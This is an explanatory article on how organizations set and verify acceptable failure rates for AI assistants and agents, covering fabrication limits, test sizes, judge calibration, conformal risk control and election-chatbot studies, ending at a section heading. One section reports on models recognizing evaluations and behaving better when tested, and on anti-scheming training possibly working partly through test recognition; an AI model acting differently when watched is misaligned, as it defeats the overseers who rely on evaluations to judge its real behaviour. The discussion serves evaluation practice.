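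The last option is to use the system's current failure rate as the limit. FutureAGI's *What Is Risk Tolerance?*, a page from a company that sells AI testing tools, recommends measuring 30 days of failures in live use before setting a threshold, because otherwise "the threshold is arbitrary". Measuring first is useful, but it doesn't establish what the board will accept. If the bank measured 0.9% and rounded it up to a limit of 1%, it would be approving 40 serious harms a year, twice the directors' total. An observed rate makes a good trigger, since a sudden rise above it means something has changed. It is defensible as a limit only if someone has also calculated the harm it implies and the board has accepted that harm.

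FutureAGI's examples are a maximum fabrication rate of 2%, one leak of personal data per million calls, and a minimum score of 0.85 for how well answers match their sources. The page doesn't show how any of these were derived, so a reader can't tell which systems, if any, they suit.

### When does zero mean zero?

Boards often declare zero tolerance for the worst outcomes, which is meaningful when engineers can make those outcomes technically impossible, or close to it. If the bank's assistant has no access to the payment system, it can't send a payment, however badly it misbehaves. An auditor can verify this by checking the assistant's permissions. In a similar example from Abbas and colleagues, an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check.

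The prohibition has to block the action itself. "The assistant must never send an unauthorized payment" is only an instruction if the assistant can send payments and has to decide for itself which ones are authorized. The bank can turn it into a prohibition by removing the assistant's access to payments or by having a separate program enforce an approved list. Someone can still misconfigure the permissions, so the bank should test the block and check it after every update.

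Zero tolerance for fabrication is different, because an assistant that writes free text will sometimes invent things. If the bank declares zero tolerance but keeps running an assistant that fabricates in 0.3% of conversations, its real limit is at least 0.3%. Under the earlier assumptions, it is accepting 12 serious harms a year without saying so. The slogan may also discourage staff from reporting failures, since every report shows that the bank has broken its own rule.

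FutureAGI's page describes the tolerance for personal data in outputs as "usually zero", but its sample limit is one leak per million calls, and one sample rule sends an alert only after the detector has fired more than five times in 24 hours. All three can be sensible in practice, but an engineer can act only on the limit and the alert rule.

A board can find out what it means by zero by asking what will happen after the first failure. If the bank would switch the assistant off after one serious harm, an assistant running at the 0.5% limit would last about 18 days on average. Few boards would approve a product on those terms. The board may instead mean that staff must investigate every serious harm and compensate the customer, which is a good rule but doesn't limit how often such harms occur.

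### Has anyone published a derivation?

No bank or AI developer appears to have published a full calculation showing how to convert its board's risk appetite into a failure rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer rated its models' risk from 1 to 5 and linked the ratings to a "maximum permissible harm", but didn't state the maximum.

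Published methods mostly start from a number that has already been chosen, although choosing it is the difficult decision. *RADE* takes the tolerated probability of each severe failure as given, and *READY or Not* does the same with its reliability target.

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, by Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), seven employees of the asset manager BlackRock, comes closest to a derivation. They start with the risks of a particular use and the risk tolerance of the people responsible for it. To measure that tolerance, they suggest offering those people hypothetical choices between accuracy and errors, then fitting a mathematical curve to the answers. A bank could ask its directors whether they would accept 20 serious harms a year to halve waiting times, then repeat the question with 10 and with 40. Sarmah and colleagues do not give the details of this step.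 Their example, that people with moderate risk tolerance might accept 5% hallucination, is only an illustration.

Their paper then shows how to use human-labeled examples to set the cutoff on an automated score that flags fabricated answers. It converts the accepted 5% into a "95% confidence level", and then into a cutoff that lets 5% of fabricated answers through, but these are different quantities. If 10% of an assistant's drafts contain a fabrication and the filter passes 5% of those, only about 0.5% of all drafts contain a fabrication and get through. If half the drafts contain one, the figure is 2.5%. A company that followed this method could end up much stricter than its board intended, and it couldn't tell without knowing how often the assistant fabricates.

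## How much testing does it take to show that a limit is met?

Suppose the bank lets its assistant fabricate in at most 0.5% of conversations, and testers read 100 conversations and find no fabrications. This is weak evidence that the assistant meets the limit, because an assistant that fabricates in 2% of conversations, four times the limit, would pass the same test 13% of the time.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

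(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is called the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean test.

| Limit | Clean trials needed | Time to grade them at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
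| 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
| 0.5% | 600 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours, or 6 years for one full-time reviewer |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 million hours, or 60,000 years |

Testing only the conversations where a failure can occur can save a lot of work. The bank limited fabrications about fraud and lost cards to 0.01% of all conversations, and showing that this limit is met would take 30,000 conversations without such a fabrication. But if 2% of conversations are about these topics, the same limit amounts to 0.5% of those, and 600 of them without a fabrication would be enough.

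### What if a few trials fail?

A few failures don't rule out a pass, but the test has to be longer. For the 0.5% limit:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.25% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 950 | 0.11% | 31% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 0.19% | 46% |
| 10 | 3,400 | 0.29% | 76% |

An assistant that fabricates at exactly the permitted rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing each of these tests. The tests differ in how often they fail an assistant that is under the limit. One that fabricates at half the permitted rate will usually fail the 600-trial test, so a bank that expects a rate near its limit should use the longer test.

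It also has to choose the row in advance. Suppose the testers plan for 600 trials, see a failure, and extend the test to 950 trials, then 1,260, then 1,550, allowing one more failure each time. An assistant that fails exactly 0.5% of the time would then have about an 11% chance of passing at one of these stages.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from aviation, where some critical systems must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

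Fixing each bug as it turns up doesn't help enough. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have needed 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years.

Having separately written programs vote on each answer doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard no matter who writes the program.

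Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reached the same conclusion by asking how much failure-free operation should change someone's beliefs. A person who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

They also considered what else could count as evidence:

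- A developer's track record helps a little. If a method has worked on 10 out of 10 similar projects, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of success on the next at 11 in 12.
- A mathematical proof can be strong evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software, and the description may be wrong about the world.
- Simple designs, and small changes to a trusted product, make errors less likely. But any change can add a new fault, and only further running without failures can restore confidence.

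Combining such evidence justifies a stronger claim than testing alone, but in their view not several orders of magnitude stronger. Even so, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested, more practically, designing the rest of the system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines that never allow engineers to assume safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The same reasoning supports using the simple payment guard described earlier with an AI agent.

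In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that how low a failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence, and rejected some readers' view that 1 in 10,000 was a general limit. Butler and Finelli had also allowed for an exception: if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to one in a billion takes about 16 months. Chatbots are closer to this exception than aircraft are, because a company can run 300,000 test conversations in parallel. Somebody still has to decide which answers are wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that once tests are easy to run, what they can show is limited by how far we can trust whatever judges the results.

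### When the grader makes mistakes

In large tests, that judge is usually another language model. Suppose the assistant's true fabrication rate is 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of fabrications but wrongly flags 1% of good answers.

measured rate = 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 1.4%

The measured rate is nearly three times the true one, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers contain no fabrication. Even an assistant that never fabricated would have a measured rate of 1%, so it could never meet a 0.5% limit under this judge.

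Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for failures, it is

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

which here gives (0.01445 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.5%. To estimate the judge's two error rates, a team needs a calibration set, meaning answers that both humans and the judge have graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such answers were enough for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. That may do for comparing two mediocre models, but it is 20 times the bank's whole limit.

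The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the judge flags 5 of 500 good answers, its false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the corrected fabrication rate could be anything from 1.2% down to zero. Estimating the corrected rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require humans to grade about 48,000 good answers. Without the judge, they could get the same precision by grading about 19,000 ordinary conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had the same problem when it used a judge to find similar points in reviews of scientific papers. The judge had wrongly matched 3 of 94 calibration pairs, so the researchers had to treat any measured rate below 3.2% as zero.

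A better use of the judge is to narrow down what people read. If it screens 100,000 conversations, it flags about 1,445, and reviewers who check all of those will find about 450 real fabrications. Dividing by the 90% catch rate gives 500, or 0.5%. The false flags no longer matter because people have removed them. The bank still needs to know the catch rate, but 200 known fabrications would fix it to between about 85% and 93%, which moves the answer only between 0.48% and 0.53%. (Chance variation in the 450 adds a bit more.)

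Any such calibration may stop working when the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by a score equivalent to the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and only 0.09 when grading another's. In one comparison, reusing a single calibration for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. So a bank that switches models should recalibrate its judge before it compares the new model's rate with the old one's.

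### Why test results may not carry over to real use

The arithmetic so far assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones the assistant will have, which they rarely are. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that the usual image test sets have little statistical foundation, because their creators pick categories and then collect whatever images are convenient. A bigger set collected in the same way has the same bias. The paper makes an exception for places that record everything, such as a hospital that keeps every X-ray for a year, but even then the results apply only to that hospital.

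A bank with chat logs is in a similar position, and developers have begun to use their own logs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which an unreleased model writes its own replies to real conversation contexts and researchers count the bad ones. OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, and for GPT-5.4 it finalized its predictions before looking at live data.

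The technical paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half between models. The simulation predicted the live rate better than the previous model's live rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than tests with deliberately hard prompts in all 4. These results are encouraging, but 15 comparisons are not many. According to gmagazine, an online magazine, the lowest rate the method can measure is 1 in 200,000 messages. More data also won't change the fact that the recorded customers were replying to the old model and might have said something else to the new one.

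Failures also come in clusters. If testers write 20 versions of each of 30 questions, they have 600 trials, but an assistant that has one fact wrong may fail all 20 versions of that question. If all versions of a question always pass or fail together, the 600 trials count as only 30, and a test with no failures supports a limit of about 10% instead of 0.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles this by resampling whole papers, rather than single pairs, to calculate its intervals. A bank could resample whole topics.

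A model can also pass a question on one run and fail it on the next, so asking each question once can miss failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore ran 15 models on the same tasks repeatedly and with different wording. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose noticeably, but reliability, which included consistency between runs, improved only a little.

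The bank's 600 clean conversations are evidence about the version it tested, and they may not count after an update. If the supplier changes the model every month, the bank has to run 600 or more new trials a month or argue that the change was too small to matter.

A failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from attackers. If one in 100,000 random prompts causes a failure, ordinary customers will rarely trigger one, but an attacker who makes 10,000 automated attempts a day would need about ten days to find one, and could then repeat it. The bank would learn more by measuring how much effort a skilled attacker needs than by testing another 100,000 ordinary conversations.

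### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the one from a test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

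How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when researchers asked it afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of conversations in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

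A model may recognize a test without behaving differently. But suppose an assistant recognizes 45% of test conversations and never fabricates in those, while fabricating in 0.9% of all other conversations. Its measured rate would be just under 0.5%, so it would appear to meet the limit, but its rate with customers would be 0.9%. Adding test conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Testing can also overstate the rate, since Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

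*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names this gap and suggests that it may affect the measured results of safety training. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, covert behavior fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a customer's request to move £1 million looks like a test during an evaluation, it will also look like one in live use, so the result may still carry over. Fake account numbers and empty databases are a problem because real customers never produce them. OpenAI's simulation did well on this measure, because models suspected a test about as often as they did in live use.

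### Choosing a cutoff with conformal risk control

So far the bank has tested an assistant as it is. It can also adjust the system until it meets the limit, using a method called conformal risk control. Suppose software gives each draft answer a risk score from 0 to 1. Drafts above a cutoff go to a human reviewer, and the rest go straight to the customer. A higher cutoff saves review time but lets more fabrications out. The bank wants fabrications to reach customers in at most 0.1% of conversations, and chooses the cutoff as follows:

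1. It collects a random sample of recent conversations that nobody used to build the system, say 9,999, and has people find the fabrications.
2. It defines a loss for each conversation, here 1 if a fabrication goes out and 0 if not. The loss needs a known maximum and must never fall as the cutoff rises.
3. For each possible cutoff, it adds up the losses, adds 1 for the worst that the next conversation could bring, and divides by 10,000.
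4. It picks the highest cutoff for which the result is no more than 0.1%.

| Cutoff | Drafts sent without review | Fabrications among them | (Fabrications + 1) ÷ 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 5 | 0.06% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 9 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 16 | 0.17% |

The bank chooses 0.4. The method works because the next conversation is no more likely to be bad than any of the 9,999 in the sample, so its expected loss is the average over all 10,000. *CORA* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that operate phone apps, with a loss of 1 when the agent carries out a harmful action.

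This example assumes that reviewers catch every fabrication sent to them. If the sample contained 50 fabrications, 41 of which went to reviewers, and reviewers missed half of those, the rate reaching customers would be about 0.3%. The bank should count those misses as losses too.

The guarantee also covers only the expected rate, averaged over all the samples the bank might have drawn, as *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out. At 95% confidence, nine fabrications in 9,999 conversations rule out only rates above about 0.16%. To be 95% sure that its own cutoff keeps the rate below 0.1%, the bank can allow at most 4 fabrications in the sample, so it has to set the cutoff at 0.2 and review nearly half of all drafts.

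The assumption most likely to fail is exchangeability, which means the new conversation and the old ones could have come in any order. A model update, a new mortgage product or a wave of attackers breaks it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas et al., 2024) extends the method to drifting data by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new case. This helps with gradual change, but no weighting can help with a kind of question the sample doesn't contain.

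### Watching live traffic

After release, the bank can sample the conversations it cares about. Reading a random 1,000 of them a week takes about 33 hours. Suppose the assistant normally fabricates in 0.4% of conversations, so reviewers find 4 conversations with fabrications in a typical week. The bank has to decide how many such conversations in a week should trigger an investigation.

If the alarm goes off at a weekly count of 8, the bank would have at least one false alarm in 93% of years, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Chance alone produces 8 or more in only 5% of weeks, but the bank checks 52 times a year. Raising the threshold to 12 would reduce the share of years with a false alarm to about 5%. If a faulty update raised the rate to 1.5%, the alarm would still go off in the first week 82% of the time, and within two weeks 97% of the time.

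The stricter alarm will usually miss a slow rise in the fabrication rate. If the rate rises to 0.6%, which is over the limit, only about 2% of weeks will reach 12 fabrications. The bank can add a quarterly check. Over 13 weeks, reviewers would expect 52 fabrications at the normal rate and 78 at the higher one. An alarm at 70 would catch the rise more than 80% of the time, with about a 1% chance of a false alarm each quarter. With both alarms running, up to about 9% of normal years would include a false alarm.

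## What rate of fabrication is acceptable?

The bank can't test whether it meets its 0.5% limit until its reviewers agree on what counts as a fabrication, and the definition they choose can change the measured rate more than a new model would.

### One answer, four scores

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's chatbot whether she can cancel a flight she booked this morning. The chatbot has the company's refund policy, and its answer contains four claims.

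| Claim | False? | Unsupported by the policy? | Invented citation? | Changes what she does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can cancel within 24 hours for a full refund | No | No | No | No |
| The refund takes about five days | No | Yes | No | No |
| After 24 hours there is a £40 fee (the policy says £60) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| See clause 14 of our terms (there are only 12) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

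Half the claims are false, three quarters lack support in the policy, and one is an invented citation. None of this affects the customer, who cancels at once and gets her money back. If the company counts answers instead of claims, this answer fails the first three measures and passes the fourth.

The last column depends on who is asking. Someone who bought a £50 ticket last week might read the same answer, cancel expecting £10 back, and get nothing. Reviewers therefore can't tell from the text alone whether an error changes a decision.

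A claim can also be false even though its source document supports it. If the refund policy document is out of date, a chatbot that repeats it accurately will mislead customers. Shoeibi and colleagues at EY count outdated references as a type of hallucination, although they note that the model is not at fault. The company should record these cases separately, because it can fix them by updating the document, whereas a better model would repeat the mistake.

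For a chatbot that works from documents, unsupported claims are usually the easiest errors to grade, since the grader needs only the answer and the documents. Errors that change decisions are closer to what a board means by "misleading customers". A company could set its limit on the rate of decision-changing errors and use the rate of unsupported claims as a trigger.

### What chatbots told voters in 2026

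Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, several groups tested how well chatbots answered questions about voting. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covered ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study of four chatbots by Forum AI.

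The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test that entered popular Google searches word for word into seven products. Its founder published the October results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
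| Gardner, October, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June, in English | Inaccurate, apart from outdated answers | 6% |
| | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, published in May, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

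The tests used different models and questions, so the table doesn't rank the chatbots. The rate also varies widely within a single test. In Forum AI's test, it rises from 36% to 90% when bias and sourcing problems are also counted.

Even the definition of a harmful error is uncertain. De la Fuente and colleagues report that 12% of English answers could mislead someone enough to affect their ability to vote, but this figure excludes incomplete answers. Their scoring guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, up to 29% of answers could have led to someone losing their vote. They also chose states with recent rule changes or legal disputes, so the national rate is probably lower.

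States United's 0% error rate is less reassuring than it looks. Partway through the test, Google's AI search began returning bare lists of links, which can hardly contain errors such as a wrong deadline. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. That leaves at most 323 written answers, so by the rule of three the true error rate could still be about 0.9%. ChatGPT also left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, which States United counted as incomplete, not inaccurate. Still, accuracy probably did improve, since a larger test the previous autumn found error rates of 6.9% for Google and 8.2% for ChatGPT.

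Averages across products hide large differences. In Gardner's October sample, Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven products gave equally many answers, the other four averaged about 7%. Press reports sometimes lead with the worst figure instead. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates "as high as 48 percent" in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. That maximum is weak evidence of the error rate in a typical guide.

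Every model in the June test also did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. A company that tested its limit only in English would miss this difference.

A single limit across all conversations would miss nearly everything in the table. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, concerned elections or voting. Even if every one had contained a falsehood, the overall error rate would have risen by only about half a percentage point. Voting questions therefore need their own limit, as the bank's fraud questions do.

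### Does the developer interface stand for the product?

Anthropic disputed Claude's result, saying some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets other companies' software query the model directly. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. NPR reported the exchange in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

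The objection is plausible. De la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for five of their six models, and they warn that these don't necessarily include the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. States United tested consumer products, but not Claude, so its result can't settle the matter. Somebody would have to put the same few hundred questions to Claude's developer interface and its consumer app on the same day and publish both rates.

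The right interface to test also depends on whose limit it is. A voter uses the app, so Anthropic's limit should apply there. A county election office that builds a chatbot through the developer interface may not get the app's safeguards. For that office, the fabrication rate measured without those safeguards is a reasonable starting point until it adds its own and tests again.

### When should a model decline to answer?

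A chatbot can fabricate less simply by answering fewer questions. Anyone who sets a limit therefore also has to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid each wrong one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing that decision into a test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

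*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, so it should answer. At 80%, it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should say that it doesn't know. (The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2 points, but the formula gives 3.)

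Most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such benchmarks, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty, so developers competing on them have a reason to train models to guess.

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 99% for 700 of them, 92% for 200, 80% for 70 and 50% for 30, and these confidence levels are accurate.

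| Threshold *t* | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score at 9 points per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 948 | 52 | 480 |
| 0.75 | 970 | 933 | 37 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 877 | 23 | 670 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 693 | 7 | 630 |

With a threshold of 0.9, 2.6% of the answers are wrong rather than 10%, because most questions are well above the threshold. Raising it to 0.95 avoids 16 more wrong answers but loses 184 right ones, or 11.5 for each error avoided. The score falls because the penalty for an error equals only 9 right answers.

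Directors can use this to state their appetite without estimating a failure rate. They could say, "We would rather withhold nine correct answers than give one false one," which means *t* = 0.9. If they would give up 99 correct answers to avoid a false one, *t* is 0.99. The bank can also calculate the ratio from the money that correct answers save and wrong ones cost. If a correct answer saves £5 of staff time and a wrong one about opening hours costs £20, the ratio is 4 to 1 and *t* is 0.8. If a wrong answer about lending terms costs £495, *t* is 0.99.

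The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes an older test in which ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 queries. It was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. Not counting the partly right answers, it would have scored below zero, worse than answering nothing, at any threshold above about 0.33.

A threshold doesn't replace a limit on the rate. If customers start asking harder questions and the assistant is 91% sure of every answer, it will meet the threshold of *t* = 0.9 and still be wrong 9% of the time. The method also fails if the model's confidence is inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing results at different thresholds. For example, the answers a model gives at 0.9 but withholds at 0.95 should be right between 90% and 95% of the time. They leave open whether existing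 models would pass.

Their scoring also treats all errors as equally serious. They agree that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a shared benchmark because its users have different applications. A bank only has to consider its own application, so it can set a separate *t* for each topic.

Declining to answer also does harm, which may fall mostly on one group. In Gardner's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker who gets no answer may be as likely to miss the registration deadline as one who gets the wrong date.

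### Limits that organizations have proposed

| Field | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Fewer than 1 unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs | Asserted by Shoeibi and colleagues |
| Tax advice | Up to 5 per 1,000 | Asserted by the same authors |
| Consulting | Up to 10 per 1,000 | Asserted by the same authors |
| Asset management | 5% hallucination | An illustration by Sarmah and colleagues |
| Medicine (Utah's acne pilot) | At least 95% agreement with physicians | Apparently asserted |
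| Voting information | No number found | Testers report rates without a pass mark |
| Law | No invented citations in a court filing | Follows from the lawyer's duty to the court |

None of the numbers in the table comes with a derivation. The EY team does give reasons for their order. Audit is strictest because its outputs feed into regulated disclosures, while experts usually interpret consulting advice before anyone acts on it. But that reasoning would equally support limits of 2, 20 and 50 per 1,000.

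EY sets the audit limit per output, which also makes it much stricter than it sounds. If a typical output contains 50 factual claims, fewer than 1 unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs means fewer than 1 in 50,000 claims. To show this with a test that finds no unsupported claims, the firm would need to check 3,000 outputs. At two minutes per claim, that would take 5,000 hours.

EY's tax limit has a different weakness. It would allow 5 unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs if staff review every flagged output within 12 hours, but an unsupported claim that isn't flagged would miss that review. A firm that produces 200,000 tax outputs a year could have 1,000 unsupported claims and still meet the limit. To judge whether that is acceptable, its partners would need to know how many of those claims reach a client and how many lead to a penalty, as in the calculation for the bank's assistant.

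In medicine, the 95% isn't a fabrication rate, because an AI could invent a detail in its explanation and still choose the cream the physician would have chosen.

Public services have many measurements of fabrication but few limits on it. Gardner said that AI systems that "can't get simple facts straight" should not provide public services, which suggests a limit close to zero. As with the bank's assistant, a limit of exactly zero would take a chatbot offline after its first wrong date.

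### Why lawyers can demand zero

In 2023, a US judge fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases, which they had believed were real. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites the episode as an example of the harm fabrication can do. Such penalties show that invented citations reach courts, but not how often models produce them, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and courts can only punish the inventions that somebody notices.

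Suppose a model invents 1 citation in 200, and a brief cites 30 cases. The chance that the brief contains at least one invented case is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%. To reduce this to 1 brief in 1,000 with a better model alone, the model would have to invent no more than about 1 citation in 30,000. Showing that it meets this limit would require checking about 90,000 citations and finding none invented.

A better model may still struggle with obscure cases. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Many court decisions are similarly obscure. Later training can teach the model to decline, and a search tool can find the real case, but neither guarantees that every citation is genuine.

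Looking up all 30 cases in a legal database takes perhaps half an hour. If the search misses 1 invented case in 1,000, only about 1 brief in 6,700 will still contain one. The check works because a case either exists or doesn't, and the database doesn't share the model's mistakes. The physicians who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages had a much harder job, since they had to spot errors in text that looked reasonable.

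Software can do part of this work. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend requiring a link to a recognized source for every claim, and having the system revise or withhold any claim that lacks one. But a source can exist without supporting the claim. States United cites a study commissioned by the New York Times in which 37% to 56% of answers from Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, referred to sources that didn't back them up. So a lawyer still has to read the cases, which takes far longer than confirming that they exist.

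The lawyer's limit of zero applies to the filed brief, so a model that invents 1 citation in 200 can still be useful for drafting if the lawyer checks the citations before filing. Voters rarely have an equivalent check. They could confirm a deadline on their state's election website, but ChatGPT mentioned that website in only 39.4% of its answers in States United's test. For voting information, the limit has to apply to what the chatbot writes, because many voters will act on it before anyone checks it.

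## What rate of unsafe tool calls is acceptable?

A tool call takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a lawyer can check a citation before filing a brief. The call may send a payment or delete a file, and sometimes nobody can reverse it. An agent also chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so errors can accumulate, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out. If a travel company's agent opens the wrong customer's booking, it may then change that booking, refund it and email a confirmation. Each later step could look correct to someone who checked it on its own.

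### Fifty calls in a row

Suppose 1 tool call in 10,000 is unsafe and a task takes 50 calls. If the calls fail independently, the chance that a task contains at least one unsafe call is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In 100,000 tasks, about 500 would contain one.

| Calls per task | Tasks with an unsafe call, at 1 in 10,000 calls | Rate per call that keeps this at 0.5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 |
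| 50 | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 2.0% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 200,000 |

A fixed limit per call allows more unsafe calls per task as tasks get longer. A company that expects to give its agents longer tasks should also set a limit per task. If unsafe calls cluster, as they would after the agent opened the wrong booking, fewer tasks contain one, but each of those tasks does more damage.

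Most of the 500 would probably do little harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about 4 of the 500 unsafe calls would be irreversible, assuming that agents err equally often on reversible and irreversible actions and that the company's mix of actions resembles Anthropic's sample, in which software engineering made up nearly half of all calls. An agent that pays suppliers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible calls. Claude classified the calls in the sample and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

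### Limits by reversibility, value and access

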